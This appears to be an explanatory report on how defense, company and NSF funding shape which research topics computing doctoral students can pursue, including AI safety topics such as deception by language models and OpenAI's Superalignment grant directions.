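When DARPA (2021) released GARD's testbed, datasets and software to the public, it described the program as a response to a "safety challenge". DARPA's *GARD* credits researchers at the University of Chicago, Google Research, IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies with tools that include the Armory testbed and APRICOT, a dataset for testing systems that detect objects in images. Georgia Tech also took part, in a team with Intel as the main contractor. Students without DARPA money can use the public tools for their own safety research, a benefit that funding figures don't measure.

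The program suited a student who wanted to stop people from fooling image classifiers, but not one who wanted classifiers to cope with blur or bad weather. DARPA excluded general robustness to noise because an attacker can create inputs that would almost never occur by chance. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program made the opposite choice, so a student interested in robust classifiers could fit one program but not the other.

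DARPA also excluded research on privacy and on new attacks, so teams had to use attacks that other researchers had already published. A student who discovered a previously unknown weakness could not make it the subject of her GARD work, even though finding such weaknesses is a common kind of safety research.

The "deception" in GARD's name meant people trying to mislead a machine learning system, so the program would not have helped the student who wants to know whether language models deceive their users. Teams could choose text as an additional type of input, but their work on language would have had to be about protecting a system from manipulated text.

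Some later programs were closer to other safety problems. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) discusses a 2021 DARPA call, Learning Introspective Control, for machines that can respond to events their designers did not predict. A student who wanted a car to notice unfamiliar conditions and slow down could probably have joined such a program. DARPA's interests included ships, ground vehicles and drone swarms.

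Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a 2022 DARPA program, combined machine learning with explicit rules and logic. DARPA wanted people to have good reason to trust an autonomous system with a task that nobody had fully specified. This is an important safety problem, since a system can follow incomplete instructions in harmful ways. But DARPA had in mind uses in surveillance, logistics, planning, and command and control. A student who objected to those uses might not want the research assistant position even if the technical question interested her.

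### Publication and nationality rules

A student's freedom to publish depends largely on whether the project counts as "fundamental research", which a federal directive defines as basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. AFOSR expects to fund only fundamental research and to allow publication, unless a program officer issues a written exclusion with a legal basis. The student's advisor must send AFOSR a copy of each peer-reviewed paper, which must acknowledge the grant and state its dollar value.

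DARPA did not expect to restrict publication of fundamental research under GARD, but it would also consider proposals for research that was not fundamental. Teams doing that research would have to accept restrictions, which could include getting DARPA's permission before publishing anything. If a project stopped being fundamental partway through, rules on protecting sensitive information would begin to apply. This could be a serious problem for a doctoral student, who normally has to publish a dissertation to graduate.

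Universities try to avoid this problem. Carnegie Mellon, which receives 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department according to Widder and colleagues, requires freedom to publish by default, but it allows restricted research in some semi-independent units and, by exception, in academic departments. A university can also do fundamental research as a subcontractor on a project that is otherwise restricted. A student therefore has reason to ask about the terms of the university's part of the project, which may differ from the main contractor's.

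Neither funder bars foreign students outright. GARD was open to non-Americans who complied with export controls, security regulations and any nondisclosure agreements. Those conditions can exclude foreign students from restricted work. AFOSR checks the people on a proposal for foreign influence, but it does not treat nationality or citizenship as a risk factor.

Before an award, these checks focus on the professor and other senior researchers. AFOSR says in one place that the disclosure rules cover every position in the proposal, and in another that they cover only senior and key personnel. A student named in the proposal therefore has reason to ask whether she must file disclosures and complete security training. One who joins later may not have to do either. After the award, though, the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, must verify each year that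 nobody listed in the grant's progress report, which may well include research assistants, belongs to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program".

A student's collaborations can also affect her advisor's funding. AFOSR requires universities to certify that the researchers covered by its rules are not actively collaborating with institutions on a list of prohibited entities. Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* warns professors that some international co-authorships can affect their eligibility for funding. If a student and her advisor write a paper with the student's former classmate at a listed university, the paper could hurt the advisor's next proposal. This matters in machine learning because so many of its students are international.

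The government has been tightening these rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the limits on collaboration partly to the defense authorization laws for 2025 and 2026. In January 2026 the Department of War ordered more spot checks and told its staff to develop automated vetting. In August it ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties and end problematic ones or risk losing funding (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *What to Know About the Pentagon's Crackdown on Universities' Foreign Research Ties*). Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* lists money from DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory as at risk. By October universities had begun to cut ties, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). Students with no foreign collaborators could still lose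 their assistantships if their university lost this funding.

### Whether the money draws research toward military ends

Widder and colleagues argue that defense funding draws academic AI research toward military ends, even when the Defense Department labels the research basic. They started with 46,175 federal funding calls and narrowed them to 7,187 documents from the department, dated 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the documents, find calls that recurred from year to year and sort passages by topic, then read a selection closely. They aimed to interpret the calls, so their examples don't show how common each kind of wording is.

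In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which funds individual professors, the Defense Department invited "blue sky" research with no product in mind. But it also required a connection to long-term national security needs and hoped to train students for the defense workforce. In another basic research call, the Army suggested that work on laser sensing could help with artillery targeting. Widder and colleagues think such calls teach applicants to see research problems as the military does, because this improves their chances of funding. They also think the word "basic" makes it easier for researchers to avoid asking how the military might use their work.

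They describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which the department praises a technique, points out that it fails in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix it. Research on robustness fits this pattern. In a 2020 call, the department praised the success of self-driving cars but noted that tiny changes in conditions could defeat deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. In a 2022 program, DARPA treated trust as key to the military's adoption of autonomous systems. A student who makes a classifier harder to fool may prevent accidents, but she may also remove one of the main reasons not to put it in a weapon. For a student worried about AI, this is a stronger objection to defense money than losing some freedom over her topic.

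By contrast, the Army Research Office's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* describes MURI as a program that has funded high-risk basic research for 40 years and regularly produced breakthroughs. This is a sponsor praising its own program, but AFOSR's rules support the view that basic research grants leave room for open work. Professors propose their own questions and can usually publish the answers, and AFOSR's control theory program discourages them from tying the work too closely to a military use.

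Some of the evidence from Widder and colleagues also suggests that academics influence the military's research agenda. The Defense Department's funding calls often took up techniques shortly after they became popular among academics. In one social science program, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm. The three researchers call the relationship "mutual enlistment" because the influence runs in both directions. Gururaja, one of the three, also acknowledges receiving some military funding, though not for this paper, so such funding evidently doesn't prevent all criticism of the military.

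They examined what the department asked for but not the grants it then made, so their evidence can't show how much professors or students changed their research. A likely explanation is that professors choose the questions and the department chooses which professors to fund. AFOSR's cybersecurity program, for instance, gives highest priority to novel ideas that could lead to new military capabilities. An advisor might be completely free to study a safety problem under an existing grant, yet struggle to win the next one if the problem has no plausible military use.

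This selection may become stricter. AFOSR closed its previous call in March 2026 for a review required by an executive order on federal grants. According to a notice on HigherGov (2025), a website that lists federal funding, the new call would ensure that every award matches the department's priorities. It is too early to tell whether this has changed which proposals AFOSR funds or only how professors word them.

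### Defense money without a project

The department also pays some students directly, through the National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate (NDSEG) Fellowship. The 2025 list has 126 recipients, 10 in AI and machine learning and another 5 in computer science. It gives each fellow's sponsoring office, discipline and university, but not their project or professor.

A fellow can therefore move to a safety problem without leaving a DARPA team short-staffed or charging unrelated work to an advisor's grant. Finding a new advisor is also easier for a student who has her own funding. She should still check how far the sponsoring office will let her move from her original field. Only US citizens and nationals can apply, which excludes most computing doctoral students. The fellowship lasts at most three years, so a fellow who needs longer to finish may have to take an assistantship on one of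 her advisor's projects.

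## Students paid with company money

Few computing doctoral students depend mainly on a company for their pay. Many more receive smaller amounts of company support through a summer internship, a gift to their advisor or free computing time. How much this support restricts a student's topic depends on what the company gets in return.

### What the student owes the company

Under a sponsored research agreement, a company pays a university for a specific project. The contract describes the work, the budget and the reports due, so it ties a student to a topic much as a federal grant does. The advisor and the company can agree to change it, which may be quick if the company likes the new idea. But a phone maker that pays for faster image classifiers has little reason to pay for research on deceptive language models instead.

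Under a typical agreement, the university owns what its researchers invent, and the company gets the first chance to license it. The company can usually also read a paper for a month or more before the group submits it, to remove confidential information and decide whether to file for a patent. A month's delay can make a machine learning student miss a conference deadline and wait several months for the next one.

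A gift comes without promised results, and it normally gives the donor no ownership or right to review papers. UNC Charlotte's *External Funding Resources*, a guide for doctoral students, describes Amazon Research Awards as unrestricted grants to professors, plus credits for Amazon's cloud computing service. Amazon invites proposals on particular subjects, such as "agentic AI" and "responsible AI", so it influences which research gets money. Once the money arrives, though, the advisor can keep paying a student whose topic has changed. An advisor who hopes for another award may still want work to show Amazon.

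Company money called a grant can still come with limits on how it is spent. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program Terms* let recipients keep the intellectual property in their proposals, but allow them to spend the money only on the approved project and related activities. An advisor could not use such a grant to pay a student who switched to an unrelated safety problem.

Some companies instead give fellowships to individual students. According to UNC Charlotte, Google's fellowship lasts up to three years and covers fields from theory to language processing. NVIDIA offers up to $50,000 for research related to the graphics processors it sells, and requires students to intern at the company first. Both fellowships are open to students from around the world, unlike some large government fellowships. But companies can stop offering fellowships at any time, and Microsoft and Meta had paused theirs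 by 2023.

OpenAI once offered graduate students one-year fellowships of $150,000 specifically for safety research, as part of its *Superalignment Fast Grants*. It asked recipients to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end.

In an industrial doctorate, the company employs the student. Under France's CIFRE scheme, a firm hires a doctoral student for three years and receives a government subsidy. The firm and a university laboratory agree on the project before it begins and sign a contract covering ownership and confidentiality, and the student works with both. If the dissertation contains trade secrets, the university can, in exceptional cases, hold the defense in private. A student who wants to change topic needs her employer's consent, and may have to find another employer if she doesn't get it.

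| Arrangement and example | Who sets the topic | Ownership and publication | Length and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored research agreement (typical terms) | Company and advisor, by contract | University usually owns inventions; company can review papers first | Fixed term; more work needs a new or extended contract |
| Gift (Amazon Research Awards) | Advisor, after Amazon picks the proposal | Donor normally has no claim on results and no review | No promise of another award |
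| Company fellowship (OpenAI's Superalignment Fellowship) | Student, within AI alignment | Student must make results public | One year; OpenAI only hoped to continue the program |
| Industrial doctorate (CIFRE) | Firm and laboratory, before the project begins | Set by contract between firm and laboratory | Three years |

Myriam Lewkowicz, a French computing professor who studies healthcare software, funds doctoral students with both company and public money. Lewkowicz (2022), in *Strategic Thinking for Sustainable Practice-Centered Computing*, writes that a company that funds a doctorate takes an interest in its success, and that the student gains work experience. But she finds it harder to ensure "fully critical thinking" with company funding. When a local hospital began adopting a new messaging system for doctors and nurses, she wanted a publicly funded student to study it so that her group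 could raise concerns and publish them. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, since a student employed by an AI company may be well placed to study how its chatbot behaves but find it hard to publish evidence that the chatbot is dangerous.

### How common company money is

Most professors in language technology have had some company money. For *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) picked one author at random from each paper at ACL 2022, the field's main conference, and searched for their CVs and web pages. The sample was 701 people, or 681 after removing those who withdrew or could not be reached. Among the faculty whose funding they could find online, 66% had received industry money at some point. The share was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe.

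Students had similar ties. Of those with information online, 74% had won a company scholarship or done a company internship, and the share was 81% among those in the United States. Internships do not necessarily affect a dissertation, so these figures are a poor measure of how many students had to work on a company's topic.

The 66% figure also counts a professor who won one small award ten years ago the same as one whose company contract pays three students today. The missing data could push the figure either way, because professors with many industry ties may be more or less likely than others to post a CV. Another researcher looked up 20 of the authors again and reached the same answer on whether they had company grants 85% of the time.

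These data predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and newer counts don't cover the years since. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the funding acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. AI companies have grown enormously since then, so the current share could be quite different.

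The two studies are compatible, because one counts people who have ever had company money and the other counts papers that acknowledge it. The paper counts are lower bounds, since authors often leave funders out. Between 2018 and 2022, about 51% of the papers acknowledged public or nonprofit funding and about 10% acknowledged company funding. An American student in language technology therefore probably has an advisor who has taken company money, but probably works on papers that someone else funded.

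An earlier study, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), covered 267 computer science professors at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). It found funding information for 149 of them, of whom 77, or 52%, had received a grant or award from a large technology company. The share among all 267 would be 29% if none of the other 118 had received one, and 73% if all of them had.

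The share was 58% both among professors who had published on AI ethics (19 of 33) and among all AI professors (48 of 83), so the companies do not seem to have favored ethics researchers, their potential critics, over other AI researchers. When past jobs, internships and funding during graduate school are also counted, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some financial tie to these companies.

### Whether company money changes the questions

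Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies gave independent scientists hundreds of millions of dollars through a research council. Much of the resulting science was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. A funder can therefore steer a field away from an awkward question without altering any results.

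The two brothers argue that something similar can happen in AI even if no company intends it, because professors who need money will propose work that companies are likely to support. As an example of company influence, they cite leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Professors who write papers with those scientists may have to go through the same company review.

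Some academics welcomed the paper that made this comparison, but those at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial", according to Williams (2021) in *The paper has been very divisive*. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is harder to trace than a death from smoking. They also can't show what technology companies intend. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents, but nothing comparable exists for technology companies.

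They admit they chose the comparison to tobacco partly because it would provoke a "negative gut reaction", which is a reason to discount its emotional force. Their more modest claim, that funding can shape research without anyone intending it, doesn't depend on the comparison. But their counts show only that professors took the money, not that the money changed the professors' research questions.

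*Research grants, sources of ideas and the effects on academic research* (Hottenrott and Lawson, 2013) comes closer to testing this. It analyzes 663 German research groups in science and engineering, using a survey from 2000 with a response rate of 24.4%. The professor heading each group rated how much various sources, such as journals, conferences and companies, had shaped the group's research agenda over the previous three years. The paper counts a source only if the professor gave it the highest of four ratings.

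On average, the groups got 8.7% of their budgets from industry. Each additional percentage point was associated with a 1.06-point higher chance that a group rated industry a highly relevant source of ideas, after adjusting for group size, past publications and other differences. For large companies alone, the increase was 0.71 points, so a group that got 20% of its budget from industry would be about 7 points more likely to rate large companies highly than a similar group that got 10%. That difference is noticeable but not overwhelming, since 29% of all groups gave large companies the top rating. Ratings of small and medium-sized companies had no clear relationship to industry funding.

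Groups that took ideas from large companies also published about 8% fewer papers over the following eight years, with about 13% fewer citations per paper, even after adjusting for their earlier records. Doctoral students need publications to get academic jobs, so working on a topic a company suggests may hurt their chances, even if they enjoy it.

Hottenrott and Lawson do not claim to show causation, and companies may simply fund groups that already work on their problems. The survey is also 26 years old and covered professors, not students, so it cannot show how often company money changes a dissertation. Groups with more public grants were more likely to take ideas from scientific journals, conferences and other research institutions. This suggests that public funding, like company funding, tends to be associated with the questions a group studies.

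In a later British study by Hottenrott and Lawson, researchers with a noncommercial grant gained fewer extra publications from it if they also had commercial funding (cited in Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022, *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?*). For a student whose advisor splits her pay between a public grant and a company project, the effect may show up as two sets of deadlines.

### Company money for safety research

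A gift may be the best money an advisor has for a student who wants to change topic. Lewkowicz says her group can spend money from direct company contracts exactly as it wants, whereas public money has to follow a budget written three or four years earlier. Gifts usually come with even fewer restrictions. The student who makes image classifiers faster could start studying deception by language models the week her advisor agreed, because there would be no grant to amend and no federal rule that her pay must match a project. The main difficulty is that gifts are often too small or irregular to support a student for several years.

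AI companies also pay directly for academic safety work. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in December 2023, offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship.

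The program was about controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI named three main research directions:

- **Weak-to-strong generalization.** When a weak supervisor trains a stronger model, does the model learn what the supervisor intended, or does it copy the supervisor's mistakes? Humans would be the weak supervisors of a superhuman system.
- **Interpretability.** What is happening inside a model, and could researchers use this knowledge to build a lie detector for AI?
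- **Scalable oversight.** How can AI help people judge work that is too complex for them to check alone, such as a million lines of code?

OpenAI also welcomed proposals on honesty, resistance to deliberate attacks, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A student who wanted to study whether language models deceive their users would have fitted this program better than any of the NSF or defense programs described earlier. The program did not require experience in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

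Half of the student award was a $75,000 stipend, and the other half was for computing and research costs. OpenAI generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. It also planned to let students discuss their work with its researchers in a chat group and at office hours. These discussions would have helped a student whose advisor knew only computer vision, though they would not have replaced an advisor.

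One year is a short time to build a dissertation on a new subject. A student who won the award at the start of her third year would have needed other funding by her fourth, with perhaps only one or two papers on the new topic. OpenAI's own commitment to the subject also changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* cites a New Yorker investigation reporting that the company had dissolved its superalignment team.

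In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for external researchers, engineers and practitioners. It runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, and its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentorship, and The Next Web reports that they must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. A doctoral student could use the fellowship to try out a safety problem, but it lasts less than five months, which is too short to fund a dissertation.

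A company that chooses the grantees may also prefer some safety problems to others. The three main directions of the Fast Grants all concerned how to control very powerful AI, not whether OpenAI should build it. The list was open-ended, so a more critical proposal might have succeeded. Still, a student who wanted to show that a company's safety tests were inadequate would have reason to seek other funding, such as a fellowship from a safety nonprofit.

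Pooling money from several companies could reduce this problem. Mohamed Abdalla, who wrote *The Grey Hoodie Project* with his brother, proposed a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities, but he told Williams that he was not optimistic about it. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, is a partial version of this idea. Its backers include governments and charities as well as OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing division. OpenAI announced a contribution of $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and the institute introduced the first grantees in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. An advisor with money from a shared fund has less reason to worry about offending any single company, although the fund still depends partly on companies' willingness to contribute.

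### Donated computing and access to models

Machine learning experiments can require more computing power than a university group can afford. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary of an article in *Science*, says that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Companies give some of this computing power to universities, often as credits for their own services. These credits can narrow a student's choice of topic even when the donor doesn't restrict it.

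Suppose an AI company gives the student credits to use its language model through an API, a connection that lets her program send questions to the model and receive answers. She can test whether the model makes false statements to users, but she usually can't examine the calculations inside it. To do that, she needs a model she can download and the hardware to run it. She may not be able to exchange her credits for that hardware. The terms of OpenAI's cybersecurity program, for instance, prohibit recipients from selling, exchanging or transferring their credits. She will therefore probably study the model's behavior, even if its inner workings interest her more.

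After a year of using credits for one company's model, a student may have code and data that all concern that model. If the credits run out, she has to find money to continue, and if the company withdraws the model, she may be unable to repeat her own experiments. Cloud computing credits, like those from Amazon, leave her more choice because she can use them to run any model she can download, and cash leaves her even more choice.

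Some safety problems require access that money can't buy. A student may need to see how a company trained its model, or to test a version from before safety training. Abdalla and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was at first unavailable to most researchers. OpenAI later opened it to the public through an API, but users could reach only some of its functions. Downloadable models avoid this problem, but they may not behave like the models that companies don't release for download.

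Abdalla and Abdalla consider it nearly impossible to do critical research on systems that companies protect as trade secrets unless the companies grant access. Researchers who want to expose a problem may therefore depend on the company responsible for it. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest laws that would require companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. Without such laws, a company can end a student's project by withdrawing her access, and an advisor who knows this may steer her toward a question less awkward for the company. The student can reduce the risk by designing experiments that also run on other companies' models, but she then has to pay for access to those too.

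## The NSF Graduate Research Fellowship

The NSF Graduate Research Fellowship dates from 1952 and has supported more than 70,000 students. It funds students rather than projects, and NSF says it should give fellows the "freedom to pursue their own research ideas". Of the arrangements covered so far, it gives students the most control over their topics for the longest time. But it pays for only three years, and students have to win it very early.

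### What a fellow receives

In August 2026 NSF published the terms for fellowships that begin in fall 2027. A fellow gets three years of pay, which she can spread over five years. For each paid year, NSF sends her university $53,000, with $37,000 for her stipend and $16,000 toward tuition and required fees. If tuition and fees cost more than that, the university must cover the difference. The full award is $159,000.

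The fellow owes no work in return. Each year she sends NSF a report on her activities, and her advisor or a program administrator confirms that she is making satisfactory progress. She must also tell NSF whether she will use the fellowship the following year, and NSF ends the fellowship if she misses the deadline. NSF claims no rights to what she invents or writes, though another sponsor might if it pays for part of the research.

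A fellow can transfer to another university after the first fellowship year and keep the award. This is valuable to a student whose department has nobody working on AI safety. A research assistant who moves usually loses her pay.

NSF places some formal limits on topic. A fellow must enroll in a degree program that matches the field she proposed, and she needs NSF's approval for any later "major changes in scope." NSF does not define "major" in its call for applications, but the rule comes right after the one about fields, so it is probably aimed mainly at students who leave their field, such as a computer scientist who wants to become a psychologist. A fellow who proposed faster image classifiers and now wants to study deception by language models would still be doing computer science. She could probably switch without difficulty, but it would be sensible to ask the official who manages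 the fellowship at her university.

### Who can apply

Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can apply. That excludes most computing doctoral students.

Applicants must also be near the start of their careers. NSF accepts final-year undergraduates, people with a bachelor's degree who have not begun graduate study, and first-year graduate students, who get a single attempt. Second-year graduate students could apply until NSF excluded them, without warning, from the 2026 competition. *Measuring the Impact of the NSF GRFP in Engineering* (Griego, 2026) reports that an NSF spokesperson said the change would return the program to its original emphasis on students just starting out. A former director of the program recalled that a significant portion of applicants had been second-years, and that students from universities with fewer resources used the extra year to gain experience.

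The change excludes a second-year student who works on making image classifiers faster but would rather study deception by AI systems. The fellowship can now help two kinds of student work on safety: those who already want to when they arrive, and those who win it for another topic and switch later.

Even first-year students have little time to apply. *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NSF released the latest terms on August 25, less than 60 days before the deadlines, although its own minimum is 90 days' notice. Computing applications were due on October 20. A student who started her doctorate that fall had about eight weeks to write a research plan and a personal statement and line up three reference letters, perhaps before she had joined a research group. If she missed the deadline, she will be in her second year by the next competition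 and can't apply under the current rules.

Many successful applicants already have a research record. Griego found that the share of engineering fellows who had published an article before the year of their award rose from 15.5% in 2000 to 69.1% in 2025. Undergraduates and first-year graduate students usually work on a professor's topic in that professor's laboratory. An applicant who has just discovered AI safety may therefore be competing against people who have already published on their proposed topics.

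### Three years out of five

A five-year doctorate includes at least two years that the fellowship does not cover. The table shows some ways a fellow could arrange her funding.

| When she wins it, and how she uses it | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting, used at once | Fellowship | Fellowship | Fellowship | Other money | Other money |
| Before starting, saved | Other money | Other money | Fellowship | Fellowship | Fellowship |
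| In her first year, used at once | Other money | Fellowship | Fellowship | Fellowship | Other money |
| In her first year, saved | Other money | Other money | Fellowship | Fellowship | Fellowship |

In the fellowship years, her pay does not depend on her advisor's grants. For the other years, she needs about $106,000 in total at the fellowship's rates, and more if her doctorate takes six years. An assistantship on her advisor's grant would tie her to that project, while teaching would take up her time. She can't cover those years with another federal fellowship, such as the Defense Department's NDSEG, because NSF forbids holding both. The rule does not cover private fellowships, including those from AI safety funders.

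When a student should use the fellowship depends on whether she already knows what she wants to study. A student who arrives wanting to work on safety has good reason to use it at once. By her fourth year, when the funding ends, she may have published enough for her advisor to win a grant on the new subject. A student who is unsure of her topic might do better to save it. She could spend two years learning to do research as an assistant on her advisor's project and still have three years of fellowship funding if she decides to switch.

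An advisor who expects to pay for a fellow's fourth and fifth years may also try to influence her work in the first three. If his only grant is for image classifiers, he may steer her toward them from the start, so that her dissertation will still fit the grant when her fellowship runs out.

Even in the years when the fellowship pays her, a fellow needs somebody to supervise her dissertation. She may also need money for experiments, since the fellowship covers only her stipend, tuition and fees. Renting processors to train a model, or paying a company for access to one, could cost more than she can afford. If her advisor charges those costs to a federal grant, the grant can again limit her choice of topic.

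A fellow brings her own stipend, so an advisor risks less by letting her try an unfamiliar subject. In July 2026 a White House report on American research praised the program for betting on people and called for giving students more power to choose their universities and advisors. NSF has also announced a pilot that will fund four-year doctorates jointly with universities and companies. That would leave fewer years unfunded, but a company that pays part of the cost may want a say in the topic.

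### How fellows compare with students who just missed out

NSF gives an "honorable mention" to strong applicants who do not get a fellowship. Most of them go on to work as research or teaching assistants, which makes them a useful comparison group. In *Training across the academy*, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) compared 1,836 fellows with 1,842 honorable mentions from the 1995 to 2005 competitions. They matched the two groups on characteristics such as field, type of university, gender and earlier publications, then followed each student from five years before the award to ten years after it.

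The fellowship had modest benefits. It raised the chance of finishing a doctorate by 2.5 percentage points and the chance of taking a postdoctoral position by 5.7 points, but had no clear effect on the chance of starting in a tenure-track job. Fellows' papers received about 4.5 more citations each. The main publication measure counts only peer-reviewed articles, so it suits machine learning poorly, since researchers in that field publish mostly at conferences. When Graddy-Reed and colleagues added conference papers, books and chapters, fellows' running total was about 0.7 publications higher on average over the ten years after the award. The fellowship did not increase the number of articles among the most productive tenth of students.

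They did not estimate these effects separately for each field, but they did report differences between fields. In the life sciences, 78% of students had published with their advisor, compared with 59% in engineering, 59% in mathematics and the physical sciences, and 34% in psychology and the social sciences. About 93% of the life scientists finished their doctorates, compared with 77% of the engineers. They do not list computing separately, so it is unclear whether machine learning students gain more or less than the average fellow.

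The matching makes the comparison much fairer, but NSF's reviewers may have chosen the fellows for strengths in their letters or research plans that the data don't capture. The analysis also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the prestige.

A student on a fellowship is more independent and may lose touch with her advisor. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), whom Graddy-Reed and colleagues cite, found that biomedical students on research assistantships were more likely to go into research careers than those on fellowships. But Graddy-Reed and colleagues found no sign that advisors neglected fellows. The fellowship raised the chance that a student ever published with her advisor by 4.2 percentage points. In a smaller comparison of 885 students, in which each advisor had supervised both a fellow and an honorable mention, the increase was 7.4 points. The fellowship did not change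 the share of a student's papers that she wrote with her advisor.

None of these results measures freedom of topic. A fellow who stays on her advisor's topic will publish more because she has more time for it, while one who uses her freedom to switch from image classifiers to deception in her third year will probably publish less for a while. Joint papers are ambiguous too, since either author could have had the idea. A better test would compare each dissertation's subject with the advisor's grants and earlier papers to see whether fellows moved further from their advisors' work than honorable mentions did.

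The most direct evidence comes from a survey by the same researchers, in which 114 fellows and honorable mentions answered an open question about the program. About 63% of the answers were positive, 31% neutral and 7% negative. One fellow said the award had been key to choosing their own research directions, and another said it had allowed riskier research. An advisor described a student's fellowship as a chance to take the laboratory's work in a new direction. But one fellow, whose department had not supported the proposal, felt isolated. These answers show that some fellows use their freedom and that a fellowship doesn't guarantee a department's interest, but not how common either experience is, especially since only about a third of the students who received the survey responded.

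Griego's 2026 study has more recent data but no comparison group. It covers 11,773 engineering fellows who won awards between 2000 and 2025, 63% of whom Griego matched to records in a publications database. Five years after the award, the median fellow had between three and six publications in the 2000s cohorts and eight in the 2020 cohort. Publication rates have risen across engineering, so the increase could have happened without the fellowship. Only 255 of the fellows were in computer science and engineering, and several of their most common journals specialize in materials or nanotechnology. The study therefore provides little evidence about machine learning students, and none about whether fellows choose different topics from other students.

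### How many fellowships NSF awards

The number of new fellowships has swung widely since 2024. The figures through 2025 come from Grant Witness (2026), and the 2026 figure comes from Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*.

| Competition | New fellowships |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,193 |
| 2023 | 2,555 |
| 2024 | 2,036 |
| 2025 | 1,500 (1,000 in April and 500 in June) |
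| 2026 | 2,599 |
| 2027 | 1,500 (NSF's estimate) |

NSF had planned 2,300 fellowships for 2025. It fell short partly because it began to set aside all three years of a new fellow's money at once, the same change that has reduced its new research grants. Grant Witness calculates that NSF committed about $258,000 per new fellowship in 2025, up from $112,000 in 2024. Both figures include money for students already in the program, so the 2025 figure is higher than the $159,000 that a fellowship costs. At that price, 1,500 new fellowships would take up about $239 million of the $387 million that NSF committed, leaving $148 million for continuing fellows. If NSF had set aside only one year's money for the new fellows, it would have committed about $228 million in total, almost exactly what it committed in 2024. This fits Grant Witness's explanation well.

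Grant Witness expected only about 1,100 awards in 2026 if NSF kept funding fellowships this way. Instead, NSF made more offers than ever before. NSF reports 2,500 awards, perhaps because it expected some students to decline their offers. Nearly 14,000 students applied, and about 19% received an offer.

If a similar number of people apply for 2027 and NSF awards 1,500 fellowships, the chance of getting one will drop to about 11%. An NSF spokesperson told Zhang that the 1,500 estimate follows the president's budget request and that the final number depends on Congress. The estimate may well be too low, since the president requested enough money for about 800 fellowships for 2026 and NSF awarded more than three times as many. But Gisèle Muller-Parker, a former program officer for the fellowship, points out that a low estimate can still do harm if it discourages students from applying.

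### The tilt toward AI and quantum science

NSF had named priority fields before 2025. Cummings (2026), in *The NSF Graduate Fellowship Was Once a Launchpad for Nobel Laureates*, an article for the grant-writing company Granted, dates the practice to 2020. The Scientist's *Scientists Oppose NSF’s New Graduate Fellowship Priority* reports that nearly 3,400 people signed a petition arguing that favoring certain fields would hamper discovery and make science less diverse.

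Muller-Parker and Susan Brennan, another former program officer, argue in *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF’s 2025 GRFP Awards* that the priorities had little effect on who won until 2025. They compare fields using NSF's public lists of winners. In earlier years, a field's share of fellowships depended mainly on how many people applied in it. In 2025, fellowships shifted toward the priority fields, most strongly in June, when NSF picked 500 more fellows from the 3,018 people it had given honorable mentions in April.

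The June round is unusually informative because reviewers had already judged every applicant in the pool to be strong. A field could not do badly just because its applicants were weak or few. Griego gives the numbers for several fields.

| Field | Honorable mentions in April 2025 | Fellowships added in June | Share promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 203 | 125 | 62% |
| Physics and astronomy | 260 | 101 | 39% |
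| Engineering | 594 | 123 | 21% |
| Life sciences | 962 | 0 | 0% |

If NSF had promoted the same share of honorable mentions in every field, computer science would have gained about 34 fellowships and the life sciences about 159. Differences in quality among the honorable mentions could explain a small gap, but hardly one this large.

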